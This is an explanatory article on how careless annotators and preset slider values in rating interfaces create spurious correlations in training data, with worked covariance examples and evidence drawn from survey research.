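# Careless Labelling and Default Ratings in Training Data: How They Create Spurious Correlations and How to Reduce Them

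## What labels, careless answers and spurious correlations are

Many machine-learning models are trained and tested on examples that people, called annotators, have labelled or rated. Suppose an annotator sees a chatbot's reply to a question about resetting a home router. Below the reply are three sliders, for quality, humour and toxicity, each running from 1 to 5 and starting at 3. The reply is correct, polite and free of jokes, so a careful reader would give it 4 for quality and 1 for both humour and toxicity. The annotator, tired after several hundred replies, presses "submit" without reading it, and the dataset records a 3 for all three ratings.

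Quality is one point too low, and humour and toxicity are each two points too high. Yet the row looks the same as one from an annotator who read a reply and found it middling on all three. One such row does little harm, but if a tenth of the rows arose this way, humour and toxicity could be correlated in the data even if funny replies were no more toxic than dull ones. A model trained on the data could then learn that correlation.

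### How labels train a model

During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the model's prediction with the recorded label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times. The calculation uses only the recorded label, even when a careful annotator would have given a different one, so the model learns patterns that come from annotators' habits in the same way as it learns patterns in the subject matter.

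A class label puts an example in a category, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for a comment on a news site. A rating places it on a numerical scale. A preference label records which of two model responses an annotator judged better. The volunteer project described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) collected all three. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged chatbot conversations. They rated messages on five-point scales for creativity, humorousness, harmlessness and other qualities, flagged hate speech and personal information, and ranked competing replies to the same message. (A ranking of three replies amounts to three preference labels.) They produced 461,292 quality ratings on 161,443 messages.

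Ratings take less work to collect than preference labels when there are many responses to judge. To build the HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate four responses to each prompt, one at a time. The work of rating grows in proportion to the number of responses, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number, so four responses make six pairs and ten make forty-five.

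In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the OpenAssistant ratings to train other models. They converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and trained a language model to rate a reply to a prompt by writing a list of values, such as quality 6, toxicity 0 and humour 9. They then had this model rate 348,600 more conversations that had no human ratings of this kind, and used the enlarged data to train a chatbot whose users can ask for, say, high quality and no toxicity. The original annotators' habits can therefore spread to conversations they never saw.

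Preference labels usually affect a language model through a reward model, which is trained on preference labels or ratings to score responses. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Kilcher and colleagues summarise it in three stages. Developers first train a language model on example conversations written by people. They then train the reward model on human rankings, so that it gives higher scores to the responses that annotators preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model until its responses earn high scores. No annotator has to judge the responses in that last stage, so if the reward model wrongly associates some property with quality, the language model learns to produce more of it. Newer training methods rely more on answers that a program can check, but human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation,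 as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the label a careful, competent annotator would give. Carelessness is only one of its causes. Dong and colleagues list misread instructions, too little expertise and a weak command of the language as causes of noise in crowd-sourced ratings, and add that some annotators are stricter than others.

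The effect of label noise on a model depends on the pattern of the noise as well as the amount. Under uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, and every wrong value is equally likely to replace the correct one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the probabilities for an error rate δ and K possible labels. The correct label is kept with probability 1 − δ, and each of the others replaces it with probability δ/(K − 1).

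Under class-dependent noise, the chance of error depends only on the true class. Annotators might mark cats as dogs more often than they mark trucks as dogs, but every cat picture would have the same chance of being marked as a dog. A table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class therefore describes the noise completely.

Feature-dependent noise is label noise whose rate or direction varies with properties of the example, such as a text's length or a picture's blurriness. No single table can describe it, because two examples of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. Islam and colleagues call it instance-dependent noise. Other papers, such as *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), use the statistical names "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random" for uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise.

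Human labelling mistakes tend to depend on the features of the example. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, with artificial label noise that depends only on a picture's class. Its statistical tests show that the human errors depend on the pictures themselves.

The pattern of label errors has a large effect on accuracy. In an experiment in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), a network learned to classify pictures of clothing from data in which 35% of the labels were wrong. On a clean test set, it reached 89% accuracy after training with uniform noise and 76% after training with feature-dependent noise. Using all the training data instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 77% under feature-dependent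 noise. Scattered errors largely cancel out as data accumulate, while errors tied to features keep biasing the model in the same direction.

The damage was also hard to notice. On held-out labels with the same kind of noise, the network scored 83% under feature-dependent noise and only 58% under uniform noise, so a developer without clean test labels would have picked the worse model. However, these errors were artificial and mostly affected pictures near the boundary between two classes, while careless annotators may mislabel different ones.

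### Careless answering and default responses

Careless answering is labelling without enough attention to the item or the instructions, whatever the reason. Much of the research on it is about questionnaires. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that the findings are useful for labelling too, since a labelling task often looks like a web survey. To give a considered answer, a person has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the options on offer. People who want to save effort cut some of these steps short, which survey researchers call satisficing.

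*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) puts the usual share of careless respondents in research samples at 8 to 12%, although individual estimates run from 3% to 46%. In its survey of 1,112 Turkish students, 126 (11.3%) failed an item that told them to choose "Neutral". This check misses anyone who chose "Neutral", the midpoint, for every item. Annotators do a different job from survey respondents, for different rewards, so their rate of carelessness may be higher or lower.

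A default response is the answer that takes an annotator the least effort to give: a preset value, a suggested label, or one habitual point on the scale. Straight-lining is giving the same answer to a run of items or to every scale on a screen. The annotator in the router example did both. Suggested labels can lead to the same behaviour, though it is harder to see. Eckman and colleagues note that annotators may come to trust the suggestions and stop correcting them.

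Careless answers can follow a pattern, such as 1-2-3-4-5 over and over. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, call the term "random responding" misleading for this reason and because people cannot produce truly random sequences. The table below uses invented error rates to show how such errors affect the toxicity rating of replies that should all be rated 1.

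| Source of error | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise in 10% of ratings | 90% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Slider left at 3 in 10% of ratings | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Short replies: slider left at 3 in 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Long replies: slider left at 3 in 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |

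When almost all the correct answers sit at one end of a scale, random clicks pull the average towards the middle. A slider left at a middle default has nearly the same effect on the average. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* describes this problem in symptom questionnaires. Most people have few symptoms, so those who click at random appear more ill than they are.

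Wrong answers coincide more often when annotators leave a default in place than when they click at random. On a five-point scale, two annotators who err at random pick the same wrong value a quarter of the time, while two who leave the slider at 3 always do. Extra ratings of the same reply spread random errors over four values, but default errors all fall on 3. Default errors are therefore systematic and keep their direction however many ratings a project collects. A single lapse also leaves every scale on the screen at its default. Dong and colleagues expected their rating model to smooth out annotators' mistakes. This is plausible for scattered mistakes, but a model has no comparable way to average out a 3 that many annotators left in place.

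Unreliable answers also lean one way in real ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more self-consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the less consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Inattention cannot fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

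### Two kinds of spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data that does not reflect the relation developers want the model to learn. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that such links are common in the data developers use to refine language models. Careless labels can create spurious correlations between two label columns, or between a property of the input and its label.

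When an annotator leaves both the humour and toxicity labels at 3, the errors in the two columns occur together. Ertuna and colleagues warn that a shared habit such as choosing the midpoint can create artificial associations between unrelated measures. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* contrasts this with random answers, which tend to weaken correlations between items. But in the mental-health research, people who clicked at random scored too high on symptoms and poorly on cognitive tests, which produced a false link between the two. Labels that aren't ratings can have the same problem. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that if one person codes both a speaker's party and the tone of the speech, the mistakes in the two codes can be correlated even after an analyst accounts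 for the text.

The rating model in *SteerLM* can learn such a link directly. It predicts ratings one after another, each based partly on the ones before it, so if quality and humour are falsely correlated in the training ratings, the model can use one to predict the other. However, a correlation between ratings does not prove that the labelling was careless. In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85, and we would expect them to rise together because a wrong answer seldom helps.

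Default ratings in a single column can create a correlation between a property of the input and its label. Length is the standard example. In the table, annotators leave the slider at its default on 5% of short replies and 30% of long ones, as they might if they lose patience with long texts. Every reply deserves a toxicity rating of 1, but the average is 1.1 for short replies and 1.6 for long ones. A model trained on these ratings could learn to predict more toxicity for longer text. If annotators defaulted equally often on short and long replies, this gap would vanish, but the humour and toxicity ratings could still be correlated.

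In preference data, length more often helps a response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, among the common errors in such data. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer partly to keep models from preferring long but unhelpful responses. They acknowledge that the correlation between length and helpfulness may be partly justified, because a longer response is likely to contain more relevant information.

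### Agreement between annotators and Cohen's kappa

Projects rarely have a careful label for every item, so they often ask two or more people to label the same items and compare the results. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which their labels match. The simple percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is much more common than the rest. If a careful annotator labels 90 of 100 comments "acceptable", a colleague who clicks "acceptable" every time without reading will agree on 90% of them.

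Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two people would agree if each kept their own overall proportions of labels but assigned them regardless of content. The careful annotator uses "acceptable" for 90% of comments and the colleague for 100%, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of cases, and they would never both choose "unacceptable". Their observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

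Another annotator does read the comments, catches 5 of the 10 unacceptable ones and wrongly flags 5 acceptable ones. Agreement with the careful annotator is again 90%, but chance agreement is lower, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Kappa reaches 1 for perfect agreement and falls below zero when annotators agree less often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, handles more than two annotators. Wang and colleagues obtained a value of 0.38 when three volunteers per prompt ranked chatbot responses by helpfulness. Careless annotators can still produce a high value. If two annotators click "acceptable" on every long comment and judge only the short ones carefully, kappa can come close to 1 even though every unacceptable long comment is mislabelled.

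Low agreement between annotators can come from legitimate differences of interpretation as well as from error. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so they can rate the same reply differently even if both read it carefully. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework for separating mistakes from such differences, though researchers dispute how much disagreement to attribute to each.

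## How default ratings create correlations that are not real

Humour and toxicity ratings can be correlated across a dataset even if they are uncorrelated among careful annotators and among careless ones. If most replies are neither funny nor toxic, a humour rating of 3 is a sign that the annotator may have left both sliders at their default, in which case the toxicity rating will also be 3. The humour rating therefore helps to predict the toxicity rating.

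### The covariance of careful and careless ratings

We can calculate the size of this effect using covariance, which measures how much two ratings move together. To find the covariance, we subtract each rating's mean from it, multiply the two differences in each row, and average the products over all rows. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

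Let e be the share of careless rows. Let D1 be the gap between the two groups' means on the first scale (the careless mean minus the careful mean), and let D2 be the same gap on the second scale. Mixing in the careless rows moves the overall mean of the first scale by e·D1. The careful group's mean then lies e·D1 from the overall mean on one side, and the careless group's mean lies (1 − e)·D1 from it on the other. The same holds for the second scale with D2. Multiplying these distances and weighting each group by its share gives the covariance that comes from the gap between the groups:

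(1 − e)·(e·D1)·(e·D2) + e·(1 − e)·D1·(1 − e)·D2 = e(1 − e)·D1·D2

Ratings also vary within each group. If C_careful and C_careless are the covariances inside the two groups, the total is:

covariance = (1 − e)·C_careful + e·C_careless + e(1 − e)·D1·D2

The formula for a single scale's variance is the same, except that the two groups' variances replace the covariances and D² replaces D1·D2.

In *Quantifying effects of rating-scale response bias*, Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons (2023) derive an expression for questionnaires that rearranges to this one. They treat each response as a draw from the intended distribution with probability 1 − e and from a contaminating distribution with probability e. Statisticians have used this model to study corrupted data since the 1960s.

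The last term is nonzero only under two conditions. Careless annotators must differ from careful ones on both scales, since a gap of zero on either scale makes the product zero. The lapses must also fall on the same rows. If annotators ignored the humour slider on some replies and the toxicity slider on an unrelated set of replies, the errors would add no covariance. Scales that share a screen are therefore more prone to spurious correlation than scales that annotators fill in at separate times.

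### An example with two unrelated traits

This example uses made-up numbers. Careful annotators rate humour at 1.5 on average and toxicity at 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the two ratings are unrelated. In 10% of the rows, the annotator leaves both sliders at 3.

The gaps are D1 = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and D2 = 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. Neither group has any covariance of its own, because the careful ratings are unrelated and the careless ones never vary. Only the last term remains:

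covariance = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.162

The variance of humour is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.09 × 1.5² = 0.779, and the variance of toxicity is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.09 × 1.2² = 0.706. The correlation is 0.162 / √(0.779 × 0.706), or about 0.22. It would be 0.12 if 5% of rows were at the default, and 0.36 if 20% were.

A careless share of 10% matches the usual estimates for surveys. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from a society of work psychologists, gives a range of 5% to 15% and adds that far more people may be careless for only part of a survey.

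Random clicking would produce a similar but weaker correlation. If the careless annotators chose each of the five points equally often, their mean rating would still be 3 and the covariance would still be 0.162, but their ratings would add scatter to both columns and lower the correlation from 0.22 to 0.17. The false correlation therefore comes mainly from the mean of the careless ratings, and a fixed default makes it stronger.

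### Inflated, hidden and reversed correlations

A fixed default pushes the covariance in the direction given by the sign of D1·D2. If careful annotators' means are on the same side of the default for both scales, the product is positive, and the default strengthens a real positive correlation and works against a real negative one. If the means are on opposite sides, as they might be for quality and toxicity, the product is negative and the effects are reversed.

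Throughout the table, the default rating is 3, the careless share is 10% and the careful ratings have standard deviations of 0.8. The means and correlation of the careful ratings vary.

| Careful means | Correlation in careful ratings | Correlation in all ratings | Effect of the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.8 | 0 | 0.22 | Creates a link |
| 1.5 and 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Inflates it |
| 1.5 and 1.8 | −0.28 | 0.00 | Hides it |
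| 1.5 and 1.8 | −0.20 | 0.06 | Reverses it |
| 4.2 and 1.8 | 0 | −0.18 | Creates a negative link |
| 3.0 and 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 | Weakens it slightly |
| 3.0 and 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |

When every careless annotator leaves the same default, the total covariance simplifies to (1 − e)·(C_careful + e·D1·D2), where e is the careless share, C_careful is the covariance of the careful ratings, and D1 and D2 are the differences between the careful means and the default. The total covariance changes sign when e·D1·D2 has the opposite sign to C_careful and is larger in size. For example, if the careful means are 1.5 and 1.8 and the default is 3, D1·D2 is 1.8. A real correlation of −0.20 then corresponds to a covariance of −0.128, so the measured correlation becomes positive when the careless share passes 0.128 / 1.8, or about 7%.

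In the last row of the table, a fixed default at the mean of the careful ratings leaves the correlation unchanged, because it reduces the covariance and both variances by the same proportion. Researchers often expect careless answers to weaken correlations. Random clicks would do so, because they add variance without adding covariance.

The middle term, e·C_careless, matters when careless annotators straight-line at different points. Suppose careful annotators average 3 on both scales and their ratings on the two scales are unrelated. Half of the careless annotators always click 2 and the other half always click 4. The gaps D1 and D2 are then zero, but a careless annotator who gives a 4 on one scale also gives a 4 on the other, so the careless ratings have a covariance of 1. If 10% of the rows are careless, the correlation in the whole dataset is about 0.15.

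Developers seldom know which of these patterns their data has. *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026) notes that the dominant form of carelessness in a survey is usually unknown, and that a wrong assumption about it can bias the estimate of how many people were careless. A developer therefore can't reliably remove the false part of a correlation by guessing the careless share and putting it into the formula.

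### What averaging several annotators changes

Many projects collect several ratings of each reply and train on the average. Suppose three randomly assigned annotators rate every reply in the humour and toxicity example, and each has a 10% chance of not moving the sliders. Assume for now that careful annotators always agree, so all the variation in their ratings reflects real differences between replies.

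About 73% of replies then have three careful annotators, 24% have one careless annotator, and nearly 3% have two or more. One careless rating moves the average only a third of the way to the default. The covariance falls to 0.054, a third of its former value, while the variances fall much less, to 0.605 and 0.581, so the correlation drops from 0.22 to about 0.09. With ten annotators per reply, it would be about 0.03.

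This improvement depends on the lapses being independent. If a project assigns replies in batches and gives the same batches to three careless annotators, 10% of the replies receive three defaults and the rest receive none. Averaging three identical ratings changes nothing, so the correlation stays at 0.22. Annotators could also lapse together because a batch is tedious or comes at the end of a long shift. If the correlation between any two annotators' lapses were 0.5, the correlation between humour and toxicity would be about 0.16.

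Averaging also helps less when careful annotators disagree, because it removes some of their scatter along with some of the false covariance. In the extreme case, the replies do not really differ and all the variation in careful ratings is personal scatter. Averaging then shrinks the scatter and the false covariance by the same factor, so the correlation remains 0.22. Real projects fall between this case and perfect agreement.

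A correlation of 0.09 is small but easy to detect in a large dataset. With about 460 replies, it would pass the usual test of statistical significance roughly half the time, and with 10,000 replies, almost always. Whether a model uses a correlation this weak depends on the training and on what else predicts the label.

### How text length becomes linked to a rating

Averaging helps less when carelessness depends on the text. This constructed example uses the same invented rates of carelessness as before, 5% on short texts and 30% on long ones, but texts of every length now deserve a mean toxicity rating of 2. With the slider starting at 3, the expected ratings are:

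short texts: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05

long texts: 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 = 2.30

The gap of 0.25 is the difference in carelessness (0.25) multiplied by the distance from the true mean to the default (1). It does not depend on the number of annotators, so a hundred per text would give the same two means as one, provided they all had these rates of carelessness.

Averaging ratings from several annotators can make the link between length and rating look stronger. Suppose half the texts are long, the true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and careful annotators agree with one another. The correlation is then about 0.15 with one annotator per text, 0.17 with three, and 0.18 with very many. It rises because averaging reduces the scatter in the ratings but doesn't change the gap in average rating between short and long texts.

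The direction of the false correlation depends on whether the default is above or below the true mean. If the scale measured quality and the true mean were 4, the same lapses would give short texts a mean of 3.95 and long texts 3.70. Long texts would appear slightly worse, although annotators had no opinion about length. If the true mean were 3, the lapses would create no gap.

The rates of 5% and 30% are assumptions, and the evidence for such a difference is indirect. Reviewing earlier research, Welz and colleagues name fatigue and boredom in long surveys as causes of inattention. But the length of a survey is more like the length of an annotator's shift than the length of one text. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) presents a method for finding the point at which a person begins to answer carelessly. If annotators also become careless partway through a session, a project that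 showed its long texts late in each session would create a correlation between text length and the default rating, even if length had no effect on attention.

*An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* cites models in which attention varies from one question to the next, depending on characteristics of the item. Wang and colleagues suggest that the OpenAssistant dataset may contain few tasks with long reference texts because these appealed less to volunteers. Someone who avoids a long text doesn't rate it, so this doesn't show whether long texts get more careless ratings. None of this work compares how often annotators leave a slider untouched on short and long texts, so a project that wants to know its own rates has to measure them.

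### Evidence from online experiments

The most detailed test of the mixture effect comes from psychiatry. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, studied 779 people in two online samples from Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), websites where people do short tasks for pay. Participants filled in questionnaires about symptoms or personality, then did a task that measures how people learn or plan. Researchers use such designs to look for links between, say, depression and poor learning.

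Symptom scores are lopsided in the same way as humour and toxicity ratings. Zorowitz and colleagues simulate the effect with a sample in which 15% of participants are careless and do badly on the task. When symptoms are common, careless and attentive people have similar symptom scores, and the correlation between symptoms and accuracy is −0.01. When symptoms are rare, careless people have higher symptom scores than attentive people, and the correlation is −0.31.

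The first sample had 386 participants, who played a fishing game with three beaches. One beach paid off 80% of the time and the others 20%. The best beach changed every 15 rounds, and players had to discover this by trial and error. Participants also filled in questionnaires, each containing a statement that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse. Of the participants, 85 (22%) gave an impossible or improbable answer to at least one of these statements, but only 26 (7%) played the game no better than chance.

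On the most lopsided questionnaires, the two groups had very different means. Scores for hypomania (unusually high mood and energy), depression and anxiety could range from 0 to 21. Attentive participants averaged 3.9, 4.8 and 4.9 respectively, while those who failed a check averaged 10.2, 10.7 and 9.7. The careless averages were close to the midpoint of 10.5, roughly what random or middling answers would produce. The groups hardly differed on two scales measuring responses to punishment and reward, where the attentive averages were nearer the middle. In the formula, D1 is the difference between the groups' mean questionnaire scores, and D2 is the difference in their performance in the game, where the careless group did worse.

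Zorowitz and colleagues then calculated the correlations between symptoms and performance under different screening rules. When they included everyone, hypomania, depression and anxiety scores correlated with almost every measure of play. Removing people who played at chance level made little difference. Removing those who had failed a check in the questionnaires eliminated many of the correlations, including all those between depression and play. Applying both rules gave much the same result as applying the questionnaire rule alone.

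A smaller sample makes any correlation harder to detect, so the researchers also removed random groups of the same size. The pattern of correlations then stayed closer to the pattern in the unscreened data, which suggests that who was removed mattered more than how many.

Screening on the game failed because carelessness in one part of the study poorly predicted carelessness in the other. The researchers picked out the most suspicious 10% of participants by game accuracy, then did the same using the questionnaire checks, and only about two in five of those in one group were also in the other. One reason may be that participants earned a bonus for playing well but nothing extra for answering the questionnaires carefully. Of 49 recent online studies the team reviewed, 39 had screened the task data, but only 19 had screened the questionnaires.

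Larger samples made false findings more common. The researchers resampled their data to create studies of different sizes, keeping the careless share at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. They tracked a correlation between depression and one measure of learning that they had already judged probably spurious. Its average size did not depend on the sample size, but the margin of error shrank as the sample grew, so the correlation reached statistical significance more often at every careless share except 5%. The same reasoning applies when a labelling team tries to compensate for careless ratings by collecting more ratings in the same way.

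The second sample, of 393 people, did a harder planning task and filled in different questionnaires. By then both recruitment services had tightened their quality controls, and 14% of participants failed a check. False correlations appeared again, but screening on either the task or the questionnaires alone removed them. Zorowitz and colleagues could not say with confidence why the samples differed, and they recommend screening each part of a study.

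The checks may have removed people who really were depressed and inattentive, and with them a real correlation. The researchers gave similar checks to patients with diagnosed depression and to healthy volunteers. Patients failed in 10 of 45 sessions and volunteers in 6 of 20, so the patients did no worse, but the groups were too small to settle the question. The study also had no independent record of who had been careless. It strongly supports the mixture explanation for these questionnaires, but it cannot show that every correlation that vanished was false.

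### How other studies fit the formula

The idea that careless answers can inflate correlations predates this experiment. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient Effort Responding*, observed that inattentive answers tend to gather around the midpoint of a scale. They predicted that the distortion would depend on how far attentive people's mean lies from that midpoint, and found this pattern in a personality questionnaire and a simulation. A third study, of employees, showed that carelessness could distort the relation between two measures. Their result corresponds to the cases in the table where both careful means are well below the default.

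Holtzman and Donnellan (2017), in *A Simulator of the Degree to Which Random Responding Leads to Biases*, checked formulas from Huang's team against simulations of particular personality traits. Random answers raised the correlation between narcissism and psychopathy by 0.16, about as much as predicted, and the correlation between secure attachment and self-esteem by 0.26, more than predicted. Both pairs are substantially correlated even without random answers, so careless answering can exaggerate a real correlation as well as create a false one.

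*Careless Responding* (2024) reanalyses data from three high-profile psychology articles whose authors had screened their participants rigorously. Without the screening, many of the reported effects would have been larger, some dramatically. The paper also reviews studies with paid online participants in two leading journals and finds that most researchers did little or no screening.

Careless answers can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024) examines how people rated themselves on the adjectives "envious" and "not envious". Anyone who reads both should give nearly opposite answers, but some participants said that both described them accurately, or that neither did. The standard estimate of the correlation was about −0.62, while an estimate that gives less weight to answers that fit the statistical model poorly was about −0.93.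 The poorly fitting answers may not all have been careless, but the contradictory ones are hard to explain otherwise.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, tested 27 pairs of opposing statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Most pairs had a clear negative correlation on Prolific and a similar service called Connect, but 26 of the 27 had a clear positive correlation in two MTurk samples, of 400 and 600 people. The correlation for the talking pair was −0.56 on Connect, −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 in the first MTurk sample.

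Kay attributes the reversals mainly to people who gave the same or nearly the same answer to one statement after another. In the formula, this effect is the covariance within the careless group. People who always agree and people who always disagree make opposite statements look alike, even if the average careless answer is the same as the average careful one.

Good track records and ordinary screening did not eliminate the false correlations. Everyone in the larger MTurk sample had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Kay excluded people who answered too fast, gave long runs of identical answers or failed simple checks. This removed 47% of the first MTurk sample, but two-thirds of the pairs still had a clear positive correlation. In the second sample, it removed 61%, and about a quarter of the pairs still had one.

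The MTurk samples may have had problems beyond straight-lining. When asked whether they were a large language model, 37% of participants in the first sample answered "yes" and 27% answered "English". Some may have used software to fill in the survey, and others may have misunderstood the question. Kay's results show how badly a dataset can fail when careless answers are very common, but they are a poor guide to how common careless answers are among a supervised team of annotators.

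### How much carelessness is too much

Welz and colleagues approached the question mathematically and calculated the greatest damage that a given share of careless answers could do. One of their measures, the breakdown value, is the smallest careless share that could drag a perfect correlation down to zero. When the careful mean is at the middle of the scale, it is:

breakdown value = V / (V + M²)

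Here V is the variance of the careful scores and M is the distance from the middle of the scale to either end, which is 2 on a five-point scale. One distribution they consider has 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% of answers on the five points. Its variance is 1.6, so the breakdown value is 1.6 / 5.6, or about 29%.

A score that averages several questions is more fragile than a single question. Averaging cancels much of the variation in careful answers, but a person who gives the same extreme answer to every question still has an extreme score. With ten such questions and a correlation of 0.2 between any two, the variance of the careful scores falls to 0.448 and the breakdown value to about 10%. Longer questionnaires also tire people, so Welz and colleagues recommend fairly short scales with a balanced number of negatively worded questions. A labelling project that averages many similar ratings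 into one "harm" score could have the same problem.

*How much carelessness is too much?* (2024), a follow-up by the same three authors, reports that a careless share as low as 5% can be enough to reverse the sign of a correlation, and that the effect varies with the type of carelessness. The breakdown value assumes the most harmful type, in which careless people choose the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. Annotators who leave every slider at 3 do less damage. In the humour and toxicity example, 5% of defaults would reverse a real correlation only if it lay between −0.14 and zero. A small careless share can therefore be harmful, but 5% is not a general threshold.

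Some surveys contain many careless answers and still give sound results. *Extent, correlates, and consequences of careless and inattentive responding* examines three surveys in which members of an occupation rated the tasks that make up their job. Such ratings help decide what a certification exam should cover. Depending on the occupation and the method of detection, 9% to 33% of respondents appeared careless. Their answers had little effect on average ratings, correlations or agreement between respondents, and no effect on the outline of the exams.

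The formula allows for this result because carelessness adds little covariance when careless and careful people have similar means on at least one of the two scales. Even a moderate addition matters less when the real correlation is strong. The detection methods may also have flagged people who were paying attention, and removing those people would change little. Each method in the study picked out a different pattern of answers, so the true careless share is uncertain. A project cannot infer the damage from the careless share alone and also needs to compare the means of the suspect and remaining ratings on each scale.

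### Whether a training dataset shows the effect

All of these studies concern surveys, in which each row is a person. In a labelling dataset, each row is usually a text, and one annotator may label thousands of them. The algebra is the same, but the share of careless rows, the default rating and how lapses cluster could all differ.

OpenAssistant is a good dataset for checking for this effect because its rating scales include humour, violence and rudeness. If most messages are serious, peaceful and polite, sliders left in the middle would raise all three ratings together. Some conditions for carelessness were also present. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users contributed a significant part of the dataset, and that about 41% of 270 surveyed contributors agreed that the tasks were repetitive.

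However, there is no evidence that OpenAssistant's scales had a preset value. Kilcher and colleagues do not mention one in their description of the labelling task. Under the guidelines, volunteers had to read each reply thoroughly and rate every criterion. In *Classifying an assistant reply*, LAION, the organisation behind the project, told them to skip a reply if they could not judge its accuracy. LAION also received a request on the project's discussion board to stop making users click an answer to the spam question every time. This suggests that the spam question had no preset answer, but it is not evidence about the rating scales.

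A correlation between humour and rudeness in the released ratings would not show that preset values caused it either, since some jokes are rude. A convincing test would need a record of which sliders the annotators had touched. Researchers do not appear to have documented any training dataset in which a preset value made the rating columns correlate, so the claim that this happens rests on the survey evidence and the arithmetic.

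Software can record a default value as if it were a judgement. *Default the peer grades to being empty*, a problem report about a peer-grading tool for students, describes a form that initially set every scale to zero, the lowest value. If a student overlooked a criterion, the form saved the zero as the classmate's grade without warning.

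## Designing the rating screen

A rating form can record a rating when the annotator fails to choose one, as the peer-grading tool did. It could instead leave the field blank or block the next item until the annotator answers. These choices take little effort before the work begins. Afterwards, researchers can distinguish the ratings annotators chose from those the software filled in only if they have a log of the annotators' clicks.

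### Satisficing and anchoring

An annotator who satisfices settles for a good-enough answer to save effort, either by leaving the preset rating in place or by taking the first acceptable option. Even an annotator who reads every word can anchor, which means starting from a value already on the screen and adjusting away from it, usually too little.

If satisficing causes the screen's effect, the effect should be strongest among people with little motivation or ability, and answers should cluster exactly on the preset or the first acceptable option. If anchoring causes it, nearly everyone should show the effect, and answers should move towards the starting value without necessarily matching it. Removing careless annotators helps against satisficing but does little against anchoring, which the project has to address by changing the screen.

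### A preset value or none

*Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019) gives three reasons why people keep a preset answer. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it, it can look like a recommendation, and people tend to stick with the status quo. The experiment had 864 paid participants, some of whom saw answer boxes that were already filled. They could keep the answer with one click, but had to drag a button out of the box to change it. Presetting an answer made it about 8 percentage points more common. The researchers had picked presets that most people would disagree with, such as "no" for having felt enjoyment the day before, so a typical preset would probably have a smaller effect.

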